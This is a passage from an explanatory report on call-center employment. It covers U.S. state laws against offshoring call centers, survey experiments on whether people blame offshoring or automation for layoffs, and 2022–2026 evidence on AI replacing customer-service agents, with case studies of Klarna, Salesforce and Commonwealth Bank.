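| Nevada, January 2020 | Moving a center, or 30% of volume, abroad | 90 days | $5,000 a day, or a sum based on local harm, if the state had subsidized the employer; otherwise up to $20,000 in total | None for 5 years |
| New York, June 2020 | Moving a center, or over 30% of employees, abroad | 90 days | Up to $10,000 a day | Repay; none for 5 years |
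| New Jersey, July 2020 | Moving a center, or 20% of volume, abroad; or staffing below 65% of what customer volume requires | 90 days for moves abroad | Up to $7,500 a day | None while listed, up to 3 years |
| Connecticut, 2021 | Moving a center, or 30% of volume, abroad | 100 days | Up to $10,000 a day | Repay; none for 5 years |

Washington State has since passed a law that requires employers to give 120 days' notice before moving a call center, or 25 percent of a typical month's work, abroad. The employer then loses access to state grants and loans for at least five years, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *If you move call center work out of the U.S.*

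The repayment rules cover the "unamortized" part of a subsidy. If a state gave a grant meant to support ten years of jobs, a company that left after six years would have to repay about 40 percent of it.

These laws passed with support from both parties. Republicans controlled Alabama's legislature, and New York's bill had 86 Democratic and 11 Republican sponsors in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *New York call center jobs act* (2019). But legislators weakened several of the bills before passing them. Nevada's original bill required employers to repay state incentives, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 271* (2019), but the enacted law does not.

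New York soon narrowed its law. The act Governor Andrew Cuomo signed on January 2, 2020, required 100 days' notice of call-center moves to other states or abroad, and required contractors to do the state's call-center work in New York. Later that month, LegiScan's *New York call center jobs act* (2020) proposed dropping moves to other states, cutting the notice to 90 days and asking agencies only to make "reasonable best efforts" to keep contract work in the state. The notice rule now in force matches that proposal.

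The change was greatest in Connecticut, where the campaign began after AT&T moved 90 to 100 jobs from Meriden to Georgia and Tennessee, according to CWA. An early draft of the bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2019) covered moves to other states, but the enacted law covers only moves abroad, so it would not have applied to the Meriden jobs. CWA District 1, the union's regional office, still celebrated a "huge win" in *Call Center Bill Signed into Law in Connecticut*.

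### An empty list

New Jersey's published list has no companies on it. The state labor department last updated the page in August 2022, two years after the law took effect. New York and Connecticut must also publish annual lists, but no published list from either state is known. No fines are known under any of these laws either. Alabama sends its list only to agencies that give out money, so the public can't check it.

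The law is unlikely to have deterred most companies from leaving, even if the list is empty. The fines apply only to companies that fail to give notice, so an employer with no state aid can file a form, wait 90 days and move the work without penalty. In 2012, employing 50 agents in the Philippines instead of the United States saved about $1.4 million a year in pay, before the extra costs of operating abroad. A heavily subsidized company would have more to lose in a state that demands repayment, but the New York amendment exempted grants and loans agreed before the law took effect.

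Companies can also shrink or move a call center without triggering the rules. New Jersey's rules compare staffing with the previous six months, so an employer can cut up to 35 percent of its hours in each half-year, according to *New Jersey Call Center Jobs Act*, a guide from NJBIA, the state's main business association. An employer that did this three times would cut nearly three-quarters of its hours in 18 months without having to give notice. The guide also suggests that a company moving its entire operation abroad would probably escape the law, although notice is required in that case, according to the labor department's page.

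Contractors create another gap. If a bank replaces a contractor in Connecticut with one in Manila, the Connecticut contractor has not relocated anything, and the bank may not count as the call-center employer. Casey's office closed this gap in the 2024 federal bill.

New Jersey's staffing rule is broader than the others in that it applies regardless of where the work goes. An employer that replaced more than 35 percent of its agents' hours with software within six months would apparently have to report it.

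Passing these laws required little of legislators. Cuomo's office promised "severe penalties" in a statement carried by the Lansing Star, and the state could do so without hiring inspectors or turning away employers. Workers gained little, partly because most of the notices go to a state official, though Nevada's must also go to the employees. New York's general layoff law already required 90 days' notice to workers in many closures.

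The notices could still have helped laid-off agents apply for trade aid by providing a public record that their company had moved its calls abroad. CWA had to gather that kind of evidence for T-Mobile's workers in 2012. But trade aid closed to new groups in July 2022.

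## Whom people blame: offshoring compared with automation

Unions and legislators who want to apply the old call-center measures to AI need the public to resent losing jobs to software as much as it resented losing them to workers in Manila. Researchers have tested whether it does, mostly by describing a layoff to people, changing only its cause, and asking what should happen next. Nearly all of these studies are about factories, and most were written before generative AI could answer a customer's call.

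The experiments built on survey research into who dislikes offshoring. In 2013 the political scientists Edward Mansfield and Diana Mutz reported that Americans' views of offshoring depended less on their own economic interests than on their feelings about outsiders. Nationalistic people, and those who rated their own racial or ethnic group above others, were especially hostile to it. That may help explain why call-center bills appealed to people who had never worked in a call center. But surveys of existing attitudes cannot show how the same people would react if a machine had taken the jobs.

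### One garment plant, six reasons for closing

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, used an invented news story to test whether the cause of a layoff matters. In the summer of 2018 they recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 5,685 responses. Everyone read about a garment plant with 900 workers. A control group read that the plant was staying open. The others read one of six versions in which it was about to close because of labor-saving technology, falling demand, bad management, a move of production to France, a move to Cambodia, or a move to Cambodia with a description of unsafe conditions and child labor there.

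Respondents then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lost their jobs, or restrict garment imports. About 70 percent of the control group chose financial help and 9 percent chose import restrictions. Among people who read about a closure, support for import restrictions averaged 20 percent, while support for financial help hardly changed. Stories about moving production abroad raised support for import restrictions two to three times as much as stories about technology or falling demand. Replacing "France" with "Cambodia" added six percentage points to support for import restrictions.

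The Cambodia result fits Mansfield and Mutz's findings, but respondents may have objected to unfair competition more than to Cambodians, because Cambodian wages are much lower than French ones. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, since the story about child labor raised demand for import restrictions among people who had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and lowered it among Donald Trump's supporters.

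Trump's supporters were more protectionist to begin with, but the stories changed views on both sides. Clinton supporters who read about production going abroad became as protectionist as Trump supporters normally were. State legislators of both parties had found similarly receptive audiences in 2004.

The experiment probably understated the reaction to machines because the only restriction it offered was on imports. Respondents who wanted to limit labor-saving technology had no way to say so. The respondents were also younger and better educated than the country as a whole, which the researchers expected to make them somewhat less protectionist.

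### Limits on machines

For *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) showed 3,154 Americans an invented article in September and October 2020 about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. Depending on the version, the jobs were lost to other American states, to other countries, to automation developed by American firms, or to automation developed by firms in Europe and Asia. Respondents rated three policies from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on imported cars, and rules limiting a company's ability to replace workers with automation.

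The table shows how respondents divided their total support among the three policies. The figures are regression estimates for the October respondents.

| Where the jobs went | Limits on automation | Tariffs | Unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American technology | 28.2% | 32.3% | 39.5% |
| Foreign technology | 30.5% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| Other US states | 29.4% | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| Other countries | 29.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |

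Compared with a move to other states, only the move abroad clearly raised total support for government action, by 9.5 points on the combined 300-point scale. Both kinds of automation drew about as much support as a move within the country. Because Michigan loses the jobs in all four stories, these results suggest that a foreign destination matters more than the loss itself.

The shifts between policies were small, however. Making the technology in the story foreign moved about two points of support from unemployment benefits to limits on automation. When asked at the end what had caused the layoffs, 37 percent of respondents chose the wrong answer. The effects were probably smaller because some respondents had misunderstood the story.

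### The demand for radical leaders

To study what kind of politician people want after a layoff, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc surveyed about 3,500 Americans between December 2021 and January 2022 for *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes* (2025). Each respondent imagined a local company laying off 1,000 people because it was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology, or going bankrupt. They then rated different kinds of leader from 0 to 10 on how well each would prevent such layoffs.

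Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc give the detailed figures in an earlier working paper, *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*. They averaged the ratings of three radical types of politician: one willing to use force, one who does not feel bound by the rules, and one who helps local people even if it upsets the rest of the country. The average was 5.0 after a bankruptcy. It was 0.21 higher after offshoring, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and 0.04 higher after automation, which could easily be due to chance.

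The offshoring effect is less than 5 percent of the starting score, so a single layoff story does not radicalize many people. The effect is consistent with Margalit's finding that voters punished presidents more for offshoring than for other job losses. Respondents were also more likely to think that political leaders should prevent layoffs caused by automation than layoffs caused by bankruptcy, and the effect of offshoring on that question was about twice as large.

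Baccini and colleagues explain the difference by group identity. They asked respondents to guess how many of the 1,000 laid-off workers were not white. People who thought offshoring mainly hurt white workers were the most likely to want a radical leader in response to it, but there was no such pattern for automation. However, white respondents pictured the victims similarly in both cases, guessing 56 fewer nonwhite workers than other respondents did for offshoring and 50 fewer for automation. The researchers also measured these beliefs but could not assign them at random, so people may hold both the beliefs and the radical views for some other reason.

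### What changes when people know it was a machine

Experiments focused on automation have mostly found weak reactions. For *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told Americans how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation. According to Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022), the information corrected people's views of the threat to American jobs but did not change their policy preferences on redistribution, immigration or trade.

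In August and September 2022, Ladreit ran an experiment with 2,977 people chosen to match the American population. They read about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20 percent of its workforce. One group learned that machines would replace the workers, and another got no explanation. A third read the machine version after learning that the World Bank ranked the US government among the world's most effective. Di Tella and Rodrik's control group had read about no job losses, so comparing Ladreit's first two groups more directly measures the effect of learning the cause.

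Knowing that machines were the cause made almost no difference to support for retraining, financial aid, higher taxes on firms, regulation, tariffs or immigration limits. One reason may be that support for helping the workers was already high. About three-quarters of the people who got no explanation wanted retraining and financial aid for the workers, and 84 percent thought firms should take responsibility for helping them.

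Ladreit offers two other explanations. Respondents who read about machines became more likely to think that firms are justified in replacing people with robots, with the share rising 4.2 points from 35.7 percent. They also became more pessimistic about technology's effect on American jobs in general, but not about its effect on their own. Even after reading the machine story, about 60 percent preferred the other answer to the robot question, that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace.

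### Misplaced blame

Nicole Wu, a political scientist, matched the occupations of people in the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large national survey, with estimates of how easily computers could take over each occupation. Workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want tighter limits on immigration, even after she accounted for education, income, party, nationalism and feelings about other ethnic groups. Wu concluded that people who feel threatened by machines blame foreigners.

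Wu's result for offshoring was weaker. Workers at higher risk were more likely to want the government to discourage it, but the difference could have been due to chance. She thought this was because so many respondents already agreed. Seventy percent wanted the government to discourage companies from hiring workers abroad, and only 4 percent wanted it to encourage them.

These workers may have had good reason to fear foreign competition, since a job at risk of automation can also be at risk of moving abroad. Wu therefore repeated the analysis for people whose work cannot easily be done abroad, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. Automation risk was still linked to hostility to trade and immigration, and in this group it was also linked to hostility to offshoring. Call-center agents are a harder case because they face both threats, so an agent who blames offshoring to Manila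 for a layoff may be right.

Ladreit tested for misplaced blame by asking people whether a robot had ever taken their job. In the group given no explanation for the layoffs, people who said yes were much more favorable to immigration limits than those who said no, by 0.42 of a standard deviation, and somewhat more favorable to tariffs. In the group told that machines were to blame, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Accurate information may therefore make people less likely to blame foreigners. However, the test is hard to interpret because people who report that a robot took their job already know the cause.

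Wu also ran an experiment with news stories like Di Tella and Rodrik's. According to Ladreit's summary, reading about automation did not on average raise support for limits on trade or immigration, but it raised support for restricting companies' use of new technology. This matters for AI bills because it suggests that people will support limits on technology when someone proposes them.

### What the explanations predict for AI

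If nationalism drives the anger over offshoring, AI should cause less of it, because the job goes to a machine rather than to someone from a rival nation or ethnic group. Chaudoin and Mangini make an economic version of this argument. They argue that voters who want their country to be self-sufficient are happy to tax imports but hesitate to restrain an industry in which their country leads, so they would tolerate American AI more readily than Chinese AI. If foreign technology began to displace American workers, Chaudoin and Mangini expect that these voters would want limits on automation in general, including the American kind.

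Under the fairness explanation, the reaction depends on how companies behave. Ladreit's question was whether firms may replace people with robots that do better work at a lower cost. Customers may be less forgiving of software that is cheaper and worse, and workers may object when they have to help build their replacement. Nobody has tested these cases, but public acceptance of factory robots may not extend to every use of AI in a call center.

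The evidence is mostly against another possibility, that people regard new technology as unstoppable and so would ask for compensation but not expect politicians to prevent the losses. Respondents in the Baccini survey expected leaders to prevent automation layoffs, Wu's respondents wanted restrictions on technology, and most of Ladreit's wanted limits on replacement. The best evidence for this possibility is the large share of support that Chaudoin and Mangini's respondents gave to unemployment benefits when American machines took the jobs.

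The most awkward prediction for unions is that workers would wrongly blame job losses from AI on trade and immigration and become more hostile to both, especially where they cannot tell what caused the losses. Call-center workers probably cannot tell, because employers hold the records of who or what took the calls. Senator Banks's proposal to make employers report AI's role in mass layoffs could correct the mistake. But if Ladreit's results hold for AI, the correction would reduce support for limits on foreigners without raising support for anything else.

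Visibility also affects whom people blame. Wu pointed out that a plant closing and moving abroad makes a good news story, while automation usually happens out of sight. Job losses are even harder to see when a call center stops replacing agents who quit.

### Experiments and surveys on AI

*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, is the closest test of the older findings. It reports a conjoint experiment, in which people judge scenarios whose features vary at random so that researchers can measure how much each feature matters. The 6,000 respondents, from the United States and Canada, considered offshoring and generative AI with different effects on jobs and prices. They were at least as favorable to AI as to offshoring in every scenario, and more favorable in some. Americans and Canadians still seem to mind automation less than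 offshoring, even when the automation is generative AI. This pattern may not be stable, since Poliscidata's summary of the same research, *Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing*, emphasizes a widening gap between the parties.

People are also hard to alarm about AI. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Menon and Zhang gave people different forecasts of when AI might take over jobs. Every forecast made people more aware of the risk, but only the most distant, 2060, made them significantly more worried about losing their jobs. The researchers suggested that people found claims of imminent disruption less credible.

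Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025) reported that 73 percent of Americans who had lost a job in the past year thought AI had nothing to do with the loss, while 13 percent thought it had played some part. The poll reached only 139 people who had lost jobs, so its margin of error is about ten points. It also measures only what people believe about their layoffs, and workers whose employers gave no reason can only guess.

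Expectations about the future are much gloomier. The 68% in Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) expect those losses within ten years. In the 2016 survey that Wu used, only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. That question was open-ended and Verasight's was directly about AI, so we can't tell from them how much opinion has changed. But the issue is clearly more prominent than when most of the experiments took place. Workers have also begun to fear for their own jobs, which weakens one of Ladreit's explanations. In recent survey research, the average American worker estimated a one-in-five chance of losing their job to AI within two years.

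*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. People who thought AI was more likely to replace them within ten years were no more or less likely to intend to vote for a right-wing or populist party, after adjusting for age, income, education and country. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, the AI company that supported the study.

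They also held a more favorable view of AI's effect on politics, which seems surprising. Jacobs found that many people who expected AI to replace them also expected it to make more work available in their industry. This was true of about half of those who valued their job mainly for its meaning, companionship or status, compared with 23 percent of those who worked mainly for the pay.

The relationship reversed when the question was about the whole industry. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry took a much more negative view of AI's political effects, especially if they valued their work for more than the pay. In Britain, where Jacobs asked additional questions, they were also more likely to believe that the political and economic system was rigged. Personal risk seems to be a poor predictor of political anger about AI. People may react more strongly when they expect their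 whole line of work to shrink, as call-center agents have reason to.

Jacobs stresses that the survey cannot establish causation, since pessimists may expect the worst of both AI and politics. It also had no questions about offshoring, so it cannot show which threat people resent more. Still, the lack of any link with populist voting is consistent with the Baccini result, in which automation did not increase the appeal of radical leaders.

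Jacobs also found that a fifth of workers would not give up their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their pay. Financial help, the most popular remedy in Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, may not satisfy these workers. In India, 27 percent of Jacobs's respondents named AI-enabled automation as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade. The sample was mostly urban and 77 percent had university degrees, so it resembles the people call centers recruit but does not represent the country. AI threatens call-center agents in both India and the United States, whose interests offshoring set against each other.

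### Can an AI company take the foreign rival's place?

Opponents of AI can point to a company, as opponents of offshoring could point to India or the Philippines. Chaudoin and Mangini came closest to testing whether this works. Their article about American automation showed the headquarters of Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, and their article about foreign automation showed the headquarters of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Of the four articles in the study, the one with Cisco led respondents to give the smallest share of their support to limits on automation, and the one with Alibaba led them to give the largest.

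Identifying an American company, Cisco, therefore did not turn people against the technology, and identifying a Chinese one had a slight effect. The experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of naming a company, because both articles about automation pictured one. Few Americans had reason to dislike Cisco, and an AI company that advertised its product as a replacement for workers might provoke more hostility.

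People do react when they blame a company, but they ask for different things. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, bad management was the only cause that increased support for financial help to workers, and it had little effect on support for import restrictions. Di Tella and Rodrik thought this was because import restrictions also help the employer, and respondents were unwilling to reward managers for their own failure. The experiment gave respondents no option to punish the company. When Ladreit offered higher taxes and more regulation, people who read about machines supported them no more overall than people who got no explanation, although support did increase among those who had never been unemployed.

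An American AI company is therefore more likely to face demands to pay for the damage than to provoke the hostility that foreign call centers did. A Chinese one would come closer to provoking that hostility. This is an inference from stories about cars, clothes and food, since no known experiment has compared a named AI company with a foreign contractor as the cause of a layoff.

None of these experiments captured another difference between call centers and factories, which is that customers deal directly with whatever replaces a call-center agent. A bank's callers have to use the new system, whereas car buyers never encounter the robot that welded their car. Callers can therefore resent being stuck with a machine even if they don't care who lost the job.

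## 2022 to 2026: AI in customer service and the jobs it replaced

Companies were automating customer service long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Recorded phone menus told customers to press a number, and early chatbots matched a typed question to a stored answer. eFunds said machines were already taking most of its benefit calls in 2004. Those systems could only follow preset paths. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can interpret a complaint in the customer's own words and write a reply. A company can use these models to help its agents or to replace them, and the effect on jobs depends heavily on which it chooses.

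### Helping agents and replacing them

An AI assistant follows a chat, or a live transcript of a call, and suggests what the agent should say next. It can also find the relevant policy and write up the notes afterwards. The agent decides what to use. An automated system deals with the customer directly. It identifies the problem, looks up the account and, in newer versions, issues the refund or changes the booking. If it can't resolve the problem, it passes the customer to a person.

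Some companies combine chatbots and human agents. Taobao, the Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, gets about 400,000 requests a day for help with refunds, returns and similar problems, according to *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Customers start with a chatbot that checks their order history and picks from a fixed set of solutions. If that fails, a human agent takes over in the same chat window, and since 2023 Alibaba has given some of those agents an AI assistant.

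The number of agents a call center needs is roughly the number of contacts multiplied by the minutes each one takes, divided by the minutes an agent can work. An AI assistant reduces the minutes each contact takes. If it helps agents resolve 15 percent more issues an hour, the center can handle the same workload with 13 percent fewer agents.

Automated systems handle some contacts from start to finish, but usually the easy ones. Suppose a center takes 10,000 calls a day, half of them simple calls that last three minutes and half difficult calls that last nine. Software that completes 4,000 of the simple calls handles 40 percent of the calls but only 20 percent of the agents' work. The remaining calls average eight minutes instead of six. A company that reports the share of contacts its software handles is therefore likely to overstate the number of jobs it could cut.

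### The early evidence on assistance

The best-known early study of AI assistance is *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed 5,179 chat agents, most of them in the Philippines, as a business software company gave them an AI assistant in stages. Some agents got it months before others, which let the economists compare the two groups. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues an hour. The version published in 2025 put the gain at 15 percent.

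New and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents gained little. With the AI assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. This suggests that the software, which was trained on past conversations, passed the best agents' habits on to beginners. Fewer agents quit, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023).

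Alibaba's later experiment only partly supports these findings. Ni and colleagues randomly assigned agents to work with or without the assistant, so differences between the groups are unlikely to have another cause. Agents who used it identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and got better ratings. But their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which suggests that the assistant did not help agents solve more problems.

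The weakest agents again gained the most, but this time the best ones got worse. Agents with ratings in the top fifth before the experiment received lower ratings when they used the assistant, and more of their customers contacted support again. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once, and the top agents spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that had been working well.

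Neither study measured whether the company later employed fewer people. The results suggest that AI assistance makes experience less valuable, much as scripts did in the 1990s. An employer that can get good work from beginners loses less when an experienced agent quits or when it moves the work to a new site abroad.

### Does cheaper service create more work?

Higher productivity reduces employment only if the amount of work stays about the same. A post on the forum LessWrong, *where will call center workers go*, argues that call-center work will stay about the same because there is a fixed "lump of calls" to answer. People do not phone their bank more often because the bank's costs have fallen. The post puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human agent and at pennies with AI.

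The opposing argument is that companies limit hours, hide the phone number or let callers wait because service is expensive. If service became cheaper, they might offer more of it, or hire contractors for work that had not been worth outsourcing. Fortune (2026) reported a version of this argument specific to offshore centers. Economists had found that an early AI translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 percent. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested that AI could similarly make it easier to trade labor between countries that speak different languages. Software that alters a speaker's accent during a call could have the same effect.

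The fixed-lump argument seems stronger for complaints and billing questions, which make up much of the work in rich countries. The trade argument explains how the Philippines could keep gaining jobs for a while even if the world total is falling, which matches the figures.

### The job figures

Global call-center employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). The company estimates employment largely from online professional profiles. In its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. The decline started in high-income countries, and the steepest fall came in the latest quarter.

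Contact centers and related back-office firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion article by the economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180 in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. It was the largest loss among the occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had listed as exposed to AI.

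*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed source on young workers. It uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do. Customer service representatives were the second-largest occupation in the most exposed group. Jamaica, which takes many American calls, has had the sharpest reported fall in outsourcing jobs, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026).

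| Who is counted | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-center workers worldwide | December 2023 to 2026 | −5.3% | Revelio Labs |
| Philippine contact-center and back-office workers | 2025 | +60,000 (about 3.7%) | The Straits Times |
| US customer service representatives | May 2024 to May 2025 | −130,180 (−4.8%) | Daily Herald |
| US workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most AI-exposed groups of occupations | November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
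| Jamaican outsourcing workers | Two years to July 2026 | About −20,000 (−33%) | Jamaica Gleaner |

### How these figures can all be true

The Philippine and American figures are compatible because companies can automate and offshore at the same time. Suppose a company has 700 agents in Ohio and 300 in Manila. It installs software that does the work of 150 agents. It then cuts 150 jobs in Ohio and moves another 100 from Ohio to Manila. The company's total staff falls by 15 percent, with a 36 percent drop in Ohio and a 33 percent rise in Manila. The Bank of Queensland's plan, which combines AI agents with a move to India, follows the same pattern.

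Growth in the Philippines also does not rule out job losses from AI, because the industry might have grown faster without it. The wider outsourcing industry, which employs about 1.9 million people, once aimed for 2.5 million by 2028 but has cut its best-case target to 2.14 million. Punongbayan calculates that the old target required growth of 9.6 percent a year, while the new one requires about 4 percent, close to the 3.7 percent the industry achieved in 2025. He sees the cut partly as a correction of an unrealistic goal.

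*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that export revenue is still rising while job growth slows. Either AI assistance or a shift toward better-paid work would produce this pattern, and the industry says it wants the second. *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) reports that the industry's strategy has moved from adding staff to developing skills in AI and higher-value services. The industry's associations also have a reason to sound confident, because their members are trying to keep foreign clients.

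American data on young workers show that companies can cut jobs without mass layoffs. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. It was therefore 19 percent lower in the exposed occupations than if it had kept pace with the others. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employers were hiring fewer young workers for exposed jobs, but those who already had such jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them.

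Customer service is especially easy to shrink through attrition because so many people leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 289,500 openings for customer service representatives a year until 2035, all of them to replace people who change occupation or stop working. Those openings equal about 11 percent of the occupation's workforce, so if employers stopped hiring, the occupation would shrink by roughly a tenth each year without layoffs.

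The decline among young workers was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to improve their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues based this distinction on records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In the more recent records, customer service was among the occupations with the most automation.

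This may explain an apparent contradiction with the earlier research that Brynjolfsson co-wrote. If an assistant helps beginners most, employers might be expected to hire more of them. But the earlier study measured how well beginners worked with an assistant on contacts that the company still gave to people. An automated system takes the simple contacts on which beginners used to learn, leaving them less to do. Punongbayan worries about the same problem in Manila and proposes paid apprenticeships.

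Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early and descriptive, and do not claim that AI caused them. Exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat from others before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Accounting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 points to 9. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The exposed groups include accountants and software developers as well as phone agents.

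Some of the losses certainly have causes other than AI. Employment in American business support services, which include contract call centers, fell by 3.0 percent in 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT's release, according to FRED's *All Employees, Business Support Services* (2025). It then fell by 6.4 percent in 2023 and 6.7 percent in 2024, a faster decline that is consistent with the arrival of AI. In Jamaica, the head of the industry association blamed low productivity, Hurricane Melissa and a shortage of workers. The hurricane struck in October 2025, well into the two-year decline there, so it can explain only part of the loss.

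Job-loss totals also leave out the pay cuts that many call-center workers take in their next job. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who changed jobs went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved into the better-paid growing fields, such as technical support and software, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher.

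### The pace compared with offshoring

FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) gives the number of full-time customer service representatives in the United States each year since 2000, which allows a rough comparison with the early 2000s. The figures come from the household survey that the American government uses to measure unemployment.

| Period | At the start | At the end | Loss | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
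| 2001 to 2004 | 1,580,000 | 1,379,000 | 201,000 (13%) | 67,000 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 2,157,000 | 1,928,000 | 229,000 (11%) | About 115,000 |

Employment has fallen faster recently than it did in the offshoring period, but not dramatically faster as a share of the workforce. The comparison probably makes offshoring look worse than it was, because the earlier period included a recession. Employment had recovered fully by 2006. The recent fall came almost entirely in 2024, and employment barely changed in 2025. The loss of 130,180 jobs in the year to May 2025 seems to conflict with this, but that figure comes from an employer survey that combines three years of responses, so it reflects changes late.

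AI also differs from offshoring in that it can eliminate jobs rather than move them abroad. Jobs lost in America in 2003 often went to Bangalore, and worldwide employment kept rising. Revelio Labs recorded no year-on-year fall until 2024. A decline of 5.3 percent is modest, but nothing comparable happened in the two decades when politicians were warning about offshoring.

Forecasts for the next decade differ widely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a loss of 141,800 jobs, or 5 percent, between 2025 and 2035. It expects software to take over more of the simple tasks while some companies keep their own service centers for complex ones.

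Altman sells the technology, and the offshoring forecasts of the 2000s are a reason to distrust large round claims. But the official projection of job losses looks too low, because the projected ten-year loss is only slightly larger than the occupation's loss in the year to May 2025. Contractors are planning for larger changes. TP, one of the world's largest call-center companies, wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The head of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI systems able to act on their own could reduce customer support costs by 25 to 50 percent.

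### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claim about replacing agents with AI. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, solved problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and would add $40 million to that year's profit. It also reported 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries, a better result than Alibaba got from using AI to help its human agents.

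Outsourcing companies employed most of the agents whose work the software took over, so Klarna could cut its spending on agents without laying off many of its own employees. The job losses occurred at the outsourcing companies, often in other countries.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. Klarna began a small pilot in which customer service agents would work remotely and choose their hours, much as Uber drivers do.

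Klarna kept the assistant and expanded its work, though news coverage treated the company's hiring of human agents as a retreat from AI. That November the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. The new human agents would mainly replace people at contractors, so the hiring affected who employed the remaining staff more than how many there were.

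### Salesforce

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, has not reversed its cuts. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in an interview released around the start of September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. By then, AI agents were handling about as many customer conversations as the human staff.

Salesforce said that support cases had declined, that it no longer needed to replace support staff who left, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into sales and other departments, so the figure does not mean that it laid off 4,000 people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same kind of reduction in the payroll data. Benioff had a commercial reason to emphasize the number, since Salesforce sells the software that made the cuts possible.

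### Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system for incoming calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which had fought ANZ's offshoring in the 2000s, said calls were increasing. Its members reported that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

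The bank's figure was a weak justification even if it was correct. At ten minutes a call, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, the weekly work of nine full-time agents. The calls would have had to average about 50 minutes to occupy 45 people.

In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized. It admitted that it had not considered all the relevant business conditions and that the jobs were not redundant. The affected employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles in the bank or leave.

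The number of calls mattered under Australian law, which generally gives an employer a defense against an unfair dismissal claim if it no longer needs anyone to do the job and has consulted its staff as required. Evidence that agents were working overtime undermined that defense. Most American agents have no similar protection, because employers there can usually dismiss people without showing that the job is no longer needed.

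The union also had an unusual advantage in evidence, because agents can see how long the queue is even though software leaves few traces visible to them. The remaining agents notice when a company cuts staff before the software has taken over the work. If the bank had waited until calls had actually fallen, the union would have had much less to show the tribunal.

### Why companies reversed their cuts

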